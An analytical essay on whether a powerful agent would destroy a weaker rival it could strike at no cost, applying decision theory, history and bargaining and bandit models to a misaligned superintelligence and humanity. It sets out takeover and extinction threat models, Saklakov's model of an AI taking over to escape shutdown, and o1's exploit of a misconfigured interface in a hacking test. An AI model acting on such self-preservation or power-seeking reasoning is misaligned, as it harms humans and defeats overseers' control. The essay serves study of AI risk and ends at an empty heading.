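# Why an Agent That Could Destroy a Rival at No Cost Might Refrain

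## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and historians have long asked what a powerful agent will do when it can destroy a weaker one and nobody can punish it. More recently, people who study AI risk have asked the same question about AI systems that might become far more capable than humans. In the simplest case, agent A is certain to succeed if it tries to destroy agent B, and trying would not use up or risk anything A has. Would A do it, and what could we infer from its choice about either agent's values?

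To strike, in what follows, means to destroy a rival or remove it for good. Restraint means not striking when one could.

### Agents, beliefs and values

An agent, broadly, is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard account, on which to act is to do something for a reason, and the reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. Acts also have unintended results. Someone who turns on a light at home may alert a burglar, and A might similarly destroy B as a by-product of a project that had nothing to do with B.

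Philosophers dispute whether a state or a machine can have goals and beliefs in the full sense. Donald Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have them, while Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute them to anything whose behaviour we can predict well by doing so. Dennett's looser test is enough for the question about A and B, and it allows both ancient Athens and a capable AI system to count as agents.

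Decision theorists turn this picture into a rule that an agent should choose the option with the greatest expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes clear that value here means value according to the agent. A cruel agent and a gentle one can therefore follow the rule equally well. The rule is for how a coherent agent ought to choose, and real people and states do not always follow it.

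An agent also acts on what it believes, true or false. The same encyclopedia's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol that she thinks is gin. Mixing the drink makes sense given her belief, but on one common view she has no reason to do it given the facts. A can make the same kind of mistake, by striking when the strike will ruin A or by holding back when a strike would have had no downside for A.

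A might care whether B lives because B's survival has intrinsic value for A, meaning that A values it for its own sake. The encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because their needs should be satisfied, and satisfying them is good perhaps because it brings pleasure. If the questions continue, eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value. Philosophers mostly want to know which things really have such value, but predicting A depends only on what A in fact values for its own sake, however odd or mistaken that may be.

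The other possibility is an instrumental reason, a reason to do something because it serves some other goal. A reason to pursue a goal is also a reason to take the means to it, and those means can be terrible. Suppose that a college can change its policy only by unanimous vote and that one old don resists every change. Someone with a reason to improve the policy then seems to have a reason to kill the don. Some philosophers accept this but add that other reasons vastly outweigh it, while others deny that there is any reason to kill him. Either way, the would-be killer need not dislike the don, who is only an obstacle to changing the policy.

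### What "no cost" leaves open

"At no cost" means that the direct cost is zero. The direct cost is the weapons, soldiers and time that the strike itself uses up or puts at risk, along with the chance that it fails. It excludes what happens after the strike, and it excludes the cost of sparing, which is what A gives up by leaving B alive, such as resources or safety. Deleting a file, for example, takes one keystroke, but whether someone deletes it depends on whether they need the space and whether they expect to want the file again.

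A simple sum collects the things that matter to A:

net gain from striking = resources freed + threat removed − direct cost − lost trade − expected penalty − intrinsic value of B to A

- Resources freed are whatever A can use once B is gone, such as land, energy or raw materials.
- Threat removed is the harm that B might have done to A later, weighted by how likely A thinks it.
- Direct cost is zero in the case at issue.
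- Lost trade is everything that A would have got from a living B, including goods, tribute, labour and information.
- Expected penalty is what others might do to A because it struck, again weighted by likelihood.
- The last term is the worth that A gives B's survival for its own sake.

The first two terms are what A would lose by sparing its rival, counted as a gain from striking. A strikes if the total is positive and refrains if it is negative.

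Suppose the resources are worth 2 to A, removing the threat is worth 1, and every other term is zero. The sum is 2 + 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 3, and A strikes. If A also values B's survival at 4, the sum becomes 2 + 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 − 4 = −1, and A refrains even though the direct cost is still zero.

Fear can make A refrain just as fondness can. If A cares nothing for B but sees one chance in ten that others will punish it with a loss of 40, the expected penalty is 4. Subtracting that from the gain of 3 again gives a total of −1. Someone who saw only the restraint could not tell whether fear or fondness caused it. A's choice also depends on what it believes the penalty will be. If it expects none, it will strike for the gain of 3, and if the penalty turns out to be 5, it will end up at −2.

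These numbers have no natural unit. An agent's utilities, which represent how strongly it prefers one outcome to another, keep the same meaning if we multiply them all by a positive constant *a* and add a constant *b*. The net gain is the utility of striking minus the utility of sparing, so *b* cancels and *a* only rescales the result. A gain of 3 could become a gain of 30, but it could never become a loss. The theory provides no way to compare A's units with B's, however. Even if B loses everything, its loss enters the sum directly only through the last term, to the extent that A cares about it.

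An indifferent agent gives B's survival no positive or negative weight for its own sake, so its last term is zero. An agent that hated B would have a negative last term, and subtracting it would add to the gain. Decision theorists use the word differently. They call an agent indifferent between two options when it finds them equally good. An agent with no feelings about B may still strongly prefer to strike because it wants the land. It would be indifferent in the decision theorist's sense too only if every term were zero or the terms cancelled out, and then the theory would permit either choice.

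Two people can agree on the whole set-up, including the zero cost, and still make different predictions about whether A will strike or refrain. They disagree about how large the remaining terms are and how large A believes them to be.

### The ring and the island

Two Greek texts contain early versions of the problem. In the second book of Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of Gyges, a shepherd who found a gold ring that made him invisible when he turned it on his finger. Gyges got himself sent to the royal court, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just person and one by an unjust person. He says both would take other people's goods or lives once they could do so safely.

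In terms of the sum, the ring cuts the expected penalty to zero, and Glaucon claims that little else had been holding anyone back. In his theory of where justice comes from, the best position is to do wrong unpunished, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. People who can neither secure the first nor escape the second agree on laws as a compromise, but a man strong enough to resist would be mad to agree. A is in that man's position when facing B. But Plato has Glaucon present this view as the received opinion, for Socrates to answer, and Glaucon supports it by saying that everyone believes in his heart that injustice pays. That is a guess about the last term for all of humanity. The story also leaves some hope for B, since Gyges killed one man and ruled the rest of the kingdom's people.

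In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides describes how Athens and its allies sent 38 ships and more than three thousand soldiers in 416 BC against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys, who asked the Melians to leave justice aside. The envoys argued that questions of right arise only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

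With arguments from justice excluded, the two sides argued about gains and losses. The Athenians said that they would gain by not destroying Melos, since they wanted it as a tributary ally, but that leaving it neutral would be dangerous because their subjects would see this as fear. The Melians replied that Athens should expect a penalty, because every neutral state would look at Melos, conclude that its own turn was coming and join Athens' enemies. They also counted on help from Sparta, which had founded their city. The Athenians thought both dangers small. They said that the neutral cities of the mainland worried them little and that the Spartans would not cross a sea that Athens controlled.

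Melos refused to submit, so Athens laid siege. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, but Athens sent reinforcements, and the Melians surrendered after some treachery inside the town. The Athenians killed the grown men they took, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent five hundred colonists to live there.

The destruction of Melos is imperfect evidence about a strike that brings the attacker no losses, though people often cite it as proof that the strong will do as they please. The siege lasted into the winter, and some Athenians died in it. Such losses are central to the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a failure to find a deal that both sides would have preferred. By Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys also preferred a submissive Melos to a ruined one, and the siege shows that Athens preferred a ruined Melos to an independent one. Whether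 a strong party strikes can therefore depend on which ways of sparing its rival are available, and the calculation should always compare striking with the best of them.

### Why the case comes up for AI

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as a system that pursues unintended objectives, whether or not it is hostile. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would set a lower bar. It would count any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

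A misaligned superintelligence might stand to humans roughly as A stands to B. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains how such a lead affects the AI's decision. He divides the decision into how much the AI wants what success would bring, how much it minds what it must do to succeed, how much it minds failing, and how good its best alternative is. His example is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system for about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and steal, and she would spend the rest of her life on the run. She may also quite like the job she has.

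If the theft could not fail, and she had so many ways to commit it that she could find one her scruples allowed, most of what deterred her would be gone. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing on AI risk is about an AI in that position, which would need only a slight instrumental reason to take over the world.

Carlsmith discusses what the word "free" has to cover in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Bostrom had imagined an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith compares this AI with an agent that wants one paperclip and also wants to spend the coming week with its family. If taking over means a month away from home, that agent may well refrain and accept a little doubt about the paperclip. The month away is a direct cost, so the takeover would not be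 free for that agent.

Scruples are harder to classify, because A might refuse to kill on principle without caring about B in particular. We could count such a refusal alongside the last term of the sum, or treat it as a limit on what A will consider, but neither is quite right.

It is uncertain how close real systems are to any of this. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of traits that would matter for a loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged such a loss "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. It is based on systems released up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

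Taking power from humans also differs from killing them, and even writers who assume the AI would win easily disagree about whether it would kill them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that both of the positive terms are above zero for an AI wholly indifferent to humans, because living things hold energy it could use and people who had built one superintelligence might build another to rival it. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, replied beneath the post that the extra resources would be something like one part in a billion or one part in a trillion. He argued that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more than a gain that small. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) emphasizes lost trade instead. In his model, even a purely acquisitive superintelligence can refrain from taking everything, because it has a stake in what living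 humans produce.

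## The case that indifference is enough to strike

The AI risk writers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone without having anything against them. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". For such an AI, the last term of the sum is zero. If lost trade and the expected penalty are also about zero, only the two positive terms remain, and even small ones favor striking.

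In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues only that an AI utterly indifferent to humans would kill them. He told commenters more than once that this does not show that humans will probably all die. That conclusion also requires the premise that the AI will not care about humans at all. He accepts the premise because he thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full.

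The two men defend the wider conclusion in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that an AI could find something more efficient than humans for almost any purpose, and that it will probably not care about people even slightly. The first point would reduce lost trade to zero, and the second would reduce the intrinsic value of B to zero. Another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, describes an AI consuming the Earth for resources as the most likely outcome of rushing ahead, but adds that the book's title does not express complete certainty. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. That figure reflects a judgment about how AI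 development will go as well as about what an indifferent AI would do.

### Resources

Soares begins with the energy in living things. He recalls that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day, although he warns that he has not checked the figure for years. The extra energy would let an AI think or build faster. If it were sending probes to other galaxies, starting sooner would let it reach some that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

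Soares argues that an indifferent AI would burn the living world for energy as long as this yielded more than it took, however much energy it was also collecting elsewhere. He is answering the common objection that the AI would go to the Sun and the asteroids instead, because they hold far more energy than Earth's forests and people. The AI might also kill people indirectly. If it built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the Sun's whole output, Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, who disagrees with much of Soares's post, thinks it more plausible that very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate.

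In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates how much sunlight such an AI would lose by leaving a hole in the shell for Earth. Sunlight at Earth's distance *d* spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², so its share is *R*²/(4*d*²). Earth's radius is 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is 150 billion metres, which makes the share about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares the request for a hole to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse.

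Yudkowsky was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI development who said superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. His argument allows that Arnault sometimes gives money away. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted it, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to spend $77 on something that doesn't interest him. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he was broke, he could do it only about two billion times, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

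This is a good reply to the argument about size. An agent with no reason to accept a loss will avoid even a small one. But because the loss is so small, the conclusion is fragile. If Earth's sunlight is worth half a billionth of the AI's income, any reason to spare humans that is worth more than that would be enough. Yudkowsky more or less grants this. He points out that a human body runs on 100 watts, so an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do it with a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, even if the solar system were not large. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the reasons to spare humans that he treats as worth nothing really are worth nothing. In the same piece, he rejects one such reason, the argument from comparative advantage, which holds that a stronger party still gains by trading with a weaker one.

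He also has to assume that at least one superintelligence would want all of the Sun's output instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. His simplest reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can solve very hard problems, and he thinks that training them to do this also teaches them not to give up.

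Yudkowsky's example is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a bug in the test kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a fresh copy of the broken software with a command that printed the string. He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that defends every pawn although nobody gave it anything like a passion for winning.

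The o1 episode is good evidence of persistence at a task that people had set, but weaker evidence that such systems will want energy without limit. Stockfish competes for pawns during a game but has no use for them afterwards. Yudkowsky argues more generally that training will probably give an AI a jumble of goals, likely including at least one that a little more energy would always serve a little better. He adds that a lazy AI might build a tireless successor, since that would be an easy way to get things done. Both points are plausible, but they are only guesses about minds that nobody has built.

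Christiano accepts that an AI might not care about people at all and might kill them incidentally for resources, but he considers this less likely than other routes to the same result. He is more worried about wars between AIs. Developing a few days faster adds almost nothing to the total resources AIs will ever have, but it could give one AI a much bigger share at a rival's expense. Such an AI might grab what humans need to live, even if the amount would be trivial in peacetime. Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead fairly easily. If he is right, the resources at stake are as small as the sunlight calculation suggests. They could be worth much more to the AI that takes them if Christiano is right, but the strike might then have a cost, because it would use up time and effort during a war.

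### What a bargain leaves the weaker side

An agent that wants its rival's land does not have to kill anyone if the rival will hand the land over. The standard model of when that happens comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight, given that war kills people and destroys wealth the states could have divided between them.

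Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Assume for simplicity that neither side minds risk for its own sake.

- A expects to get *p* − *a* from fighting, so it will accept any share of at least *p* − *a*.
- B expects to get 1 − *p* − *b* from fighting, so it will accept any deal in which A's share is at most *p* + *b*.

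Both sides therefore prefer peace to war whenever A's share falls between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. If A has a 70% chance of winning and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, A expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. If they settle on 0.7, each gets 0.1 more than it expects from war. The range is *a* + *b* wide because that is how much the two sides together save by not fighting.

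Now suppose A is certain to win at no cost, so that *p* = 1 and *a* = 0. A expects to get 1 from fighting and will accept nothing less. B expects to lose everything and bear the cost *b* as well, so it would rather give everything up. The only deal left is one in which B keeps nothing, because B's share can't exceed the cost of A's attack. If the attack cost A 0.05, B could keep up to 0.05, since A would be no better off fighting for it.

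Fearon assumes that war is costly for both sides and does not discuss the limiting case of a free strike. He does say that two sides with no war costs would still prefer a deal if both disliked risk, because a deal spares them the gamble. But when B's rival is certain to win, there is no gamble to avoid, so disliking risk gives the rival no reason to spare B.

A gets 1 whether B surrenders everything or A destroys B, so A is indifferent between the two outcomes in the decision theorist's sense. The model therefore predicts that B will lose everything it has, but not whether A will kill it. The slightest further consideration could decide that. A would spare B if a living B were a little useful, and kill it if a living B were a slight nuisance.

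For humans facing a superintelligence, though, there may be little difference between being dispossessed and being destroyed. A dispossessed rival survives only if it keeps what it needs to live, and the resources in dispute might include sunlight, farmland and a breathable atmosphere. People who lost all of these would die whether or not anybody meant to kill them.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs of roughly human power. He leaves out much stronger systems because he thinks models of strategic conflict stop being interesting there, just as they don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. The costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. This agrees with the result for *p* = 1 and *a* = 0, though Goldstein treats it as a reason to study something else.

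In the version of the model he uses, war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the sides are fighting over. An AI that was sure to win would get 1 − *d* by fighting and 1 by accepting a surrender. If it wanted the power stations and factories intact, it would have a reason to prefer surrender, and humans could bargain for a share of up to *d*. This damage is a direct cost, so a strike at no cost excludes it by definition. A real strike on a rival whose property the attacker wants would probably cause some.

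Goldstein also thinks AIs and humans are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into a chance of military victory, and there has never been such a war to learn from. AIs might analyse the evidence very differently from people. Humans who think of AIs as docile tools might also put their own chance of winning at 100%.

A disagreement of this kind can lead A to destroy a rival that would otherwise have surrendered. Suppose B wrongly believes that it has a 30% chance of winning a war, and that fighting would do it damage equal to 0.1 of what is at stake. B will refuse any settlement that leaves it with less than 0.2. A knows that it would win for certain and without loss, so it will not let B keep that much. A therefore strikes, although B would have given up everything if it had known the true odds. The Melians' hope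 of help from Sparta may have had a similar effect.

### Rivals that might grow stronger

Soares's second reason is that humans might build another superintelligence, which could be a serious competitor to the first AI even if humans on their own were not. He argues that an AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to make all its infrastructure safe against whatever they built next. This reason corresponds to the threat removed in the sum, which can be positive even if B owns nothing that A wants.

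Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the security motive almost by itself. An AI earns one unit of reward for every time step in which it is running. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *s* at each step, and it then earns nothing more. If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost *C*, misses its reward for that step, and is safe forever after. The discount factor γ says how much it cares about the future, so that a reward one step away is worth γ times as much as a reward now. The two options are worth:

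- cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *s*))
- taking over: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

If γ = 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperating is worth about 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore does better by taking over if *C* is less than about 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, that threshold falls to about 3.7 steps' worth, because the AI gives less weight to the future rewards that taking over would protect.

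Even when *C* is zero, an impatient AI may decline to take over. For a 1% shutdown chance, Saklakov finds that taking over beats cooperating only if γ is above about 0.91. Below that, the AI declines because it would miss reward during the takeover itself, a loss not counted in *C*. If it kept that reward, taking over would be worth 1 / (1 − γ), which beats cooperating for any agent that gives the future any weight and faces any risk of shutdown.

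Several of Saklakov's assumptions favour attack: the takeover never fails, the chance of shutdown is fixed whatever the AI does, and the AI cannot make humans trust it more. Saklakov also uses "confrontation" for anything that permanently ends human control, including disabling an off-switch. The model therefore gives an AI a motive to get free of humans, but does not cover whether it would then kill them. He also analyses humans who shut the AI down first because they expect it to turn on them, but that case depends on mutual fear and on humans having the power to shut it down.

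The model also leaves out resources, so the AI gains nothing from a takeover except safety. If *s* is zero, cooperating is worth 100 to an AI with γ = 0.99 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, so an AI that humans could not shut down would leave them alone.

That suggests an obvious reply to Soares, which is that a rival weak enough to destroy at no cost is too weak to be a threat. If an AI could wipe out humanity with certainty and without effort, it could presumably also stop people from switching it off, so a strike would remove almost no threat. On this view, the security reason applies to an AI strong enough to win but not strong enough to be safe, and a strike by such an AI would probably have a direct cost. Christiano similarly thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but that the danger from humans would be negligible for a very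 powerful one.

But a weak rival may not stay weak. In a multi-period version of his model, Fearon works out when this is reason enough to attack. B is weak now and might promise never to demand anything if A leaves it alone. Nobody can hold B to that promise, though, and once B is stronger it can demand more, and A will have to agree or fight a harder war. A attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept from a stronger B. Fearon stresses that this can be true even if A doesn't fear a later attack or doubt B's motives.

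Let B's chance of winning a war be *q*₁ today and *q*₂ from the next period on, let *a* be what a war costs A, and let δ be the discount factor. With the letters changed to fit A and B, Fearon's condition for A to attack now is:

δ*q*₂ − *q*₁ > *a*(1 − δ)²

If B has no chance of winning today and the strike is free, *q*₁ and *a* are both zero and the condition becomes δ*q*₂ > 0, so any future strength in B is enough for A to strike. If the strike has a cost, small dangers may not be worth removing. Suppose δ = 0.9 and B will later have a 5% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.045, and A will hold back if a war would cost it more than 4.5 times what the whole prize is worth in one period. Powell (2006) describes large, rapid shifts in power as the common element in several kinds of war that start because one side cannot commit to a deal, but when striking is free, even a small shift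 can be enough.

The rejoinder therefore succeeds within the model, but only if *q*₂ is above zero. A superintelligence might improve faster than anything humans could build, in which case B would fall further behind. Soares has to assume that a second superintelligence could in principle catch up with the first, or at least cause it some trouble. That seems more likely soon after the first one appears than a century later.

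In historical cases, this motive is rarely the only one. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon does not think this fear caused the First World War by itself. An experiment can isolate the motive better.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had students in Nanjing play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, a "rising" player offered a "declining" player some part of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepted or fought. A fight ended the game and cancelled any earlier deal. Both players paid 5 tokens to fight, and the winner took 20. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second. Only the declining player could start a fight, so that player didn't have to worry about being attacked first.

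Fighting early was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage, and once it was stronger, it had no reason to offer more. A declining player who cared only about expected winnings would therefore always fight at once. The researchers then changed one feature of the game at a time. Across all versions, 470 participants played 20 rounds each, in most versions with a randomly chosen partner every round.

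| Version of the game | What theory predicts | Rounds with a fight in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | war | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning cut to 70% | peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise for the second stage is binding | peace | 44.3% |
| Players exchange messages before each round | war | 28.9% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | war | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | peace | 26.8% |
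| Fighting costs 1 token each | war | 71.8% |

Early fights were much more common when fighting cost less, as Soares would expect. They rose from about a quarter of rounds to nearly three quarters as the cost fell from 9 tokens to 5 and then to 1. At a cost of 9 tokens, they almost disappeared in the later rounds. Even after being offered all 10 tokens, declining players fought 65.2% of the time when fighting cost 1 token, compared with 7.8% when it cost 9.

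But even at a cost of 1 token, when an early fight was worth 15 on average, players held back in more than a quarter of rounds. Some may have preferred a certain 10 to a gamble. Talking to the other player cut early fights by about half, although nothing they said was binding. The participants were also plainly not indifferent agents. In the baseline game, 11% of those who reached the second stage fought there, even though accepting would have earned them more. They almost always did so because the total offer was below 10 tokens, and they seem to have been paying to punish a split they thought unfair. The stakes were also low, since losers lost a few tokens rather than their lives, and the session paid each student about $10. The experiment supports the claim that cheaper strikes and larger shifts in power make people more likely to attack early. It doesn't show how often an agent with no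 concern for fairness would refrain when striking cost nothing, because the researchers tested neither such an agent nor a free strike.

Goldstein expects shifts in power between humans and AIs to be large, sudden and hard to predict. More computing power and data make AI systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AIs may come to improve themselves. A bargain can also shift power. An AI becomes weaker if it agrees to have an off-switch, and humans become weaker if they agree to let it improve itself, so any compromise changes the terms of the next one. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities partly because of these shifts.

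In Goldstein's scenario the AI is the rising power, so humans have a motive to strike early, although an AI that foresaw this might strike first. In Soares's scenario the AI is already dominant, and humans might rise again by building a second superintelligence. The same AI could pass through both positions. It might attack early, at considerable loss to itself, because humans could still stop it, and later have to decide whether to destroy survivors who could not harm it at that point.

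At that later stage it could also keep the survivors weak. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. A stronger party can also remove those sources by force. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it did not have to destroy Iraq to do so. An AI worried about a competitor could likewise destroy data centres and chip factories, then watch for anyone trying to rebuild them.

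Soares answers that watching humans would be difficult, because they are clever and would try to get round any surveillance. He thinks that killing them sounds much easier. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a society of AIs that already had superintelligent machines everywhere could easily spare several to police each human. The commenter seems to be right about the difficulty, at least if the AI is as far ahead of humans as Soares usually supposes. But if watching humans took any effort at all and killing them took none, an indifferent AI would kill them unless it had some other reason to want them alive.

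## The case that a living rival is worth more than a dead one

An agent that cares nothing for its rival may still want what the rival makes, and it may lose more in trade by destroying the rival than it would gain. Economists have long thought about this, mostly in the case of rulers who live off subjects too weak to resist.

### Bandits who stay

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and used his army against roving bandits. Most residents apparently much preferred him to the bandits, although the bandits soon moved on and Feng robbed the residents continuously.

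Olson argues that a bandit who is passing through has no reason to leave anything behind. One who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking only part of what people produce, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. The settled bandit also has a reason to forbid killing and maiming, since his victims pay him taxes.

Olson expects this "stationary bandit" to still take as much as he can, raising the tax rate until any further increase would lose him money. If that rate is one third, the last dollar he collects shrinks the territory's income by three dollars, and his third of the loss cancels the dollar he gained. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk.

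The bandit's restraint depends on how far ahead he looks. A ruler with no interest in future output behaves like a roving bandit. A ruler who thinks only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than that year's tax on it. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler will seize it unless he expects to stay in power for about a decade or more.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizing business, and gives Stalin and Mao as examples of rulers who don't fit. A ruler with other aims may ruin his subjects even though he knows he will lose revenue. Likewise, the prospect of losing trade restrains any agent A only to the extent that A wants what its rival B produces.

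### Thompson's four cases

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. The superintelligence wants to make paperclips and needs zinc to do so, but humans own the zinc. Thompson first assumes that humans can defend themselves, then removes their protections.

**Humans can impose sanctions.** The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Suppose an unpunished theft is worth 10 to the AI, trade 3 and a punished theft −5. Humans will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 6 by tolerating it and 4 by punishing it, they will punish, and the AI, foreseeing this, will trade. If they would lose 8 by punishing it, they will let the theft go, and the AI will steal. The AI holds back here only when it expects a penalty, so this case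 has little bearing on an AI that can strike without losing anything.

**Humans can flee to a competing AI.** Now no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and humans can move some of their zinc production there. The AI can take everything or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. In each period it gets *S* from taking everything, a smaller amount *T* from skimming, and a still smaller amount *L* once people have moved production away. Trade would earn it less than any of these, so it never trades. If it takes everything even once, people leave for good. The AI therefore compares two streams of income, where δ is again the discount factor:

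- skimming forever: *T* / (1 − δ)
- taking everything once and *L* from then on: *S* + δ*L* / (1 − δ)

The AI skims if δ(*S* − *L*) ≥ *S* − *T*, meaning that the discounted loss it would suffer in the next period from taking everything is at least as large as what it would gain today. Humans will carry out their threat to leave because the competing AI takes less from them than an AI that takes everything.

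**One AI has no competitor but is patient.** The AIs might collude, or one might become far stronger than the rest. Humans then have no moves left, but the same inequality still applies. *T* is now a tax, and *L* is what the AI can take each period from people who have already lost everything once and see little point in producing much again. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *L* is 2, the condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 28. With δ = 0.3, taxing is worth about 8.6 and taking everything about 10.9, so a short-sighted AI like this would take everything.

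Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence would lie in the future. He also warns that giving AIs short-term goals could backfire. Some researchers think such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but one that became powerful anyway would have more reason to grab what it could at once. A patient AI might promise to cap its share so that people would produce more. Olson is less hopeful about such promises because nobody in an autocracy can hold the ruler to them.

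In this case "taking everything" still leaves people alive to produce a little. If the AI killed them and could not make zinc without them, *L* would be zero, and it would prefer taxing whenever δ was at least 0.4. So as long as people are the only source of zinc and the AI has no other use for their land, it has a stronger reason not to kill them than not to rob them.

**The AI has no long-term stake.** Suppose the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same people. Thompson borrows his answer from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI will steal any large surplus of zinc, so humans make only what they need and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Once paid, they deliver, because the AI would otherwise take what little they had. The deal gives the AI *E* after a wait,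 which is worth β*E* today, where β is its discount factor for the wait. If it ignores humans and looks elsewhere, it gets *I*. It therefore pays in advance if β ≥ *I*/*E*. With *E* = 5 and *I* = 3, β must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores humans, who go on living at subsistence level.

Thompson concludes that a powerful, misaligned AI leads to the worst outcome only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, humans cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This follows from his assumptions, but it depends heavily on two of them.

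One claim is that the AI can ignore people at no loss to itself. But ignoring them would mean leaving them their land and sunlight, which Soares and Yudkowsky think the AI would refuse to do.

The other assumption is that the AI cannot replace people with something better. Suppose that after killing everyone it could run the zinc mines with machines and get 7 per period, compared with 6 from taxing humans. If it still got 10 in the first period, it would never choose to tax, however patient it was. Now suppose that replacing people was slow, so that the AI got only 1 in the first period and 7 in each one after that. With δ = 0.5, taxing would be worth 12 and replacing people 8, so the AI would let them live. A more patient AI, with δ = 0.9, would get 60 from taxing and 64 from replacing people, so it would kill them, whereas in Thompson's version patience protects humans.

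### Comparative advantage

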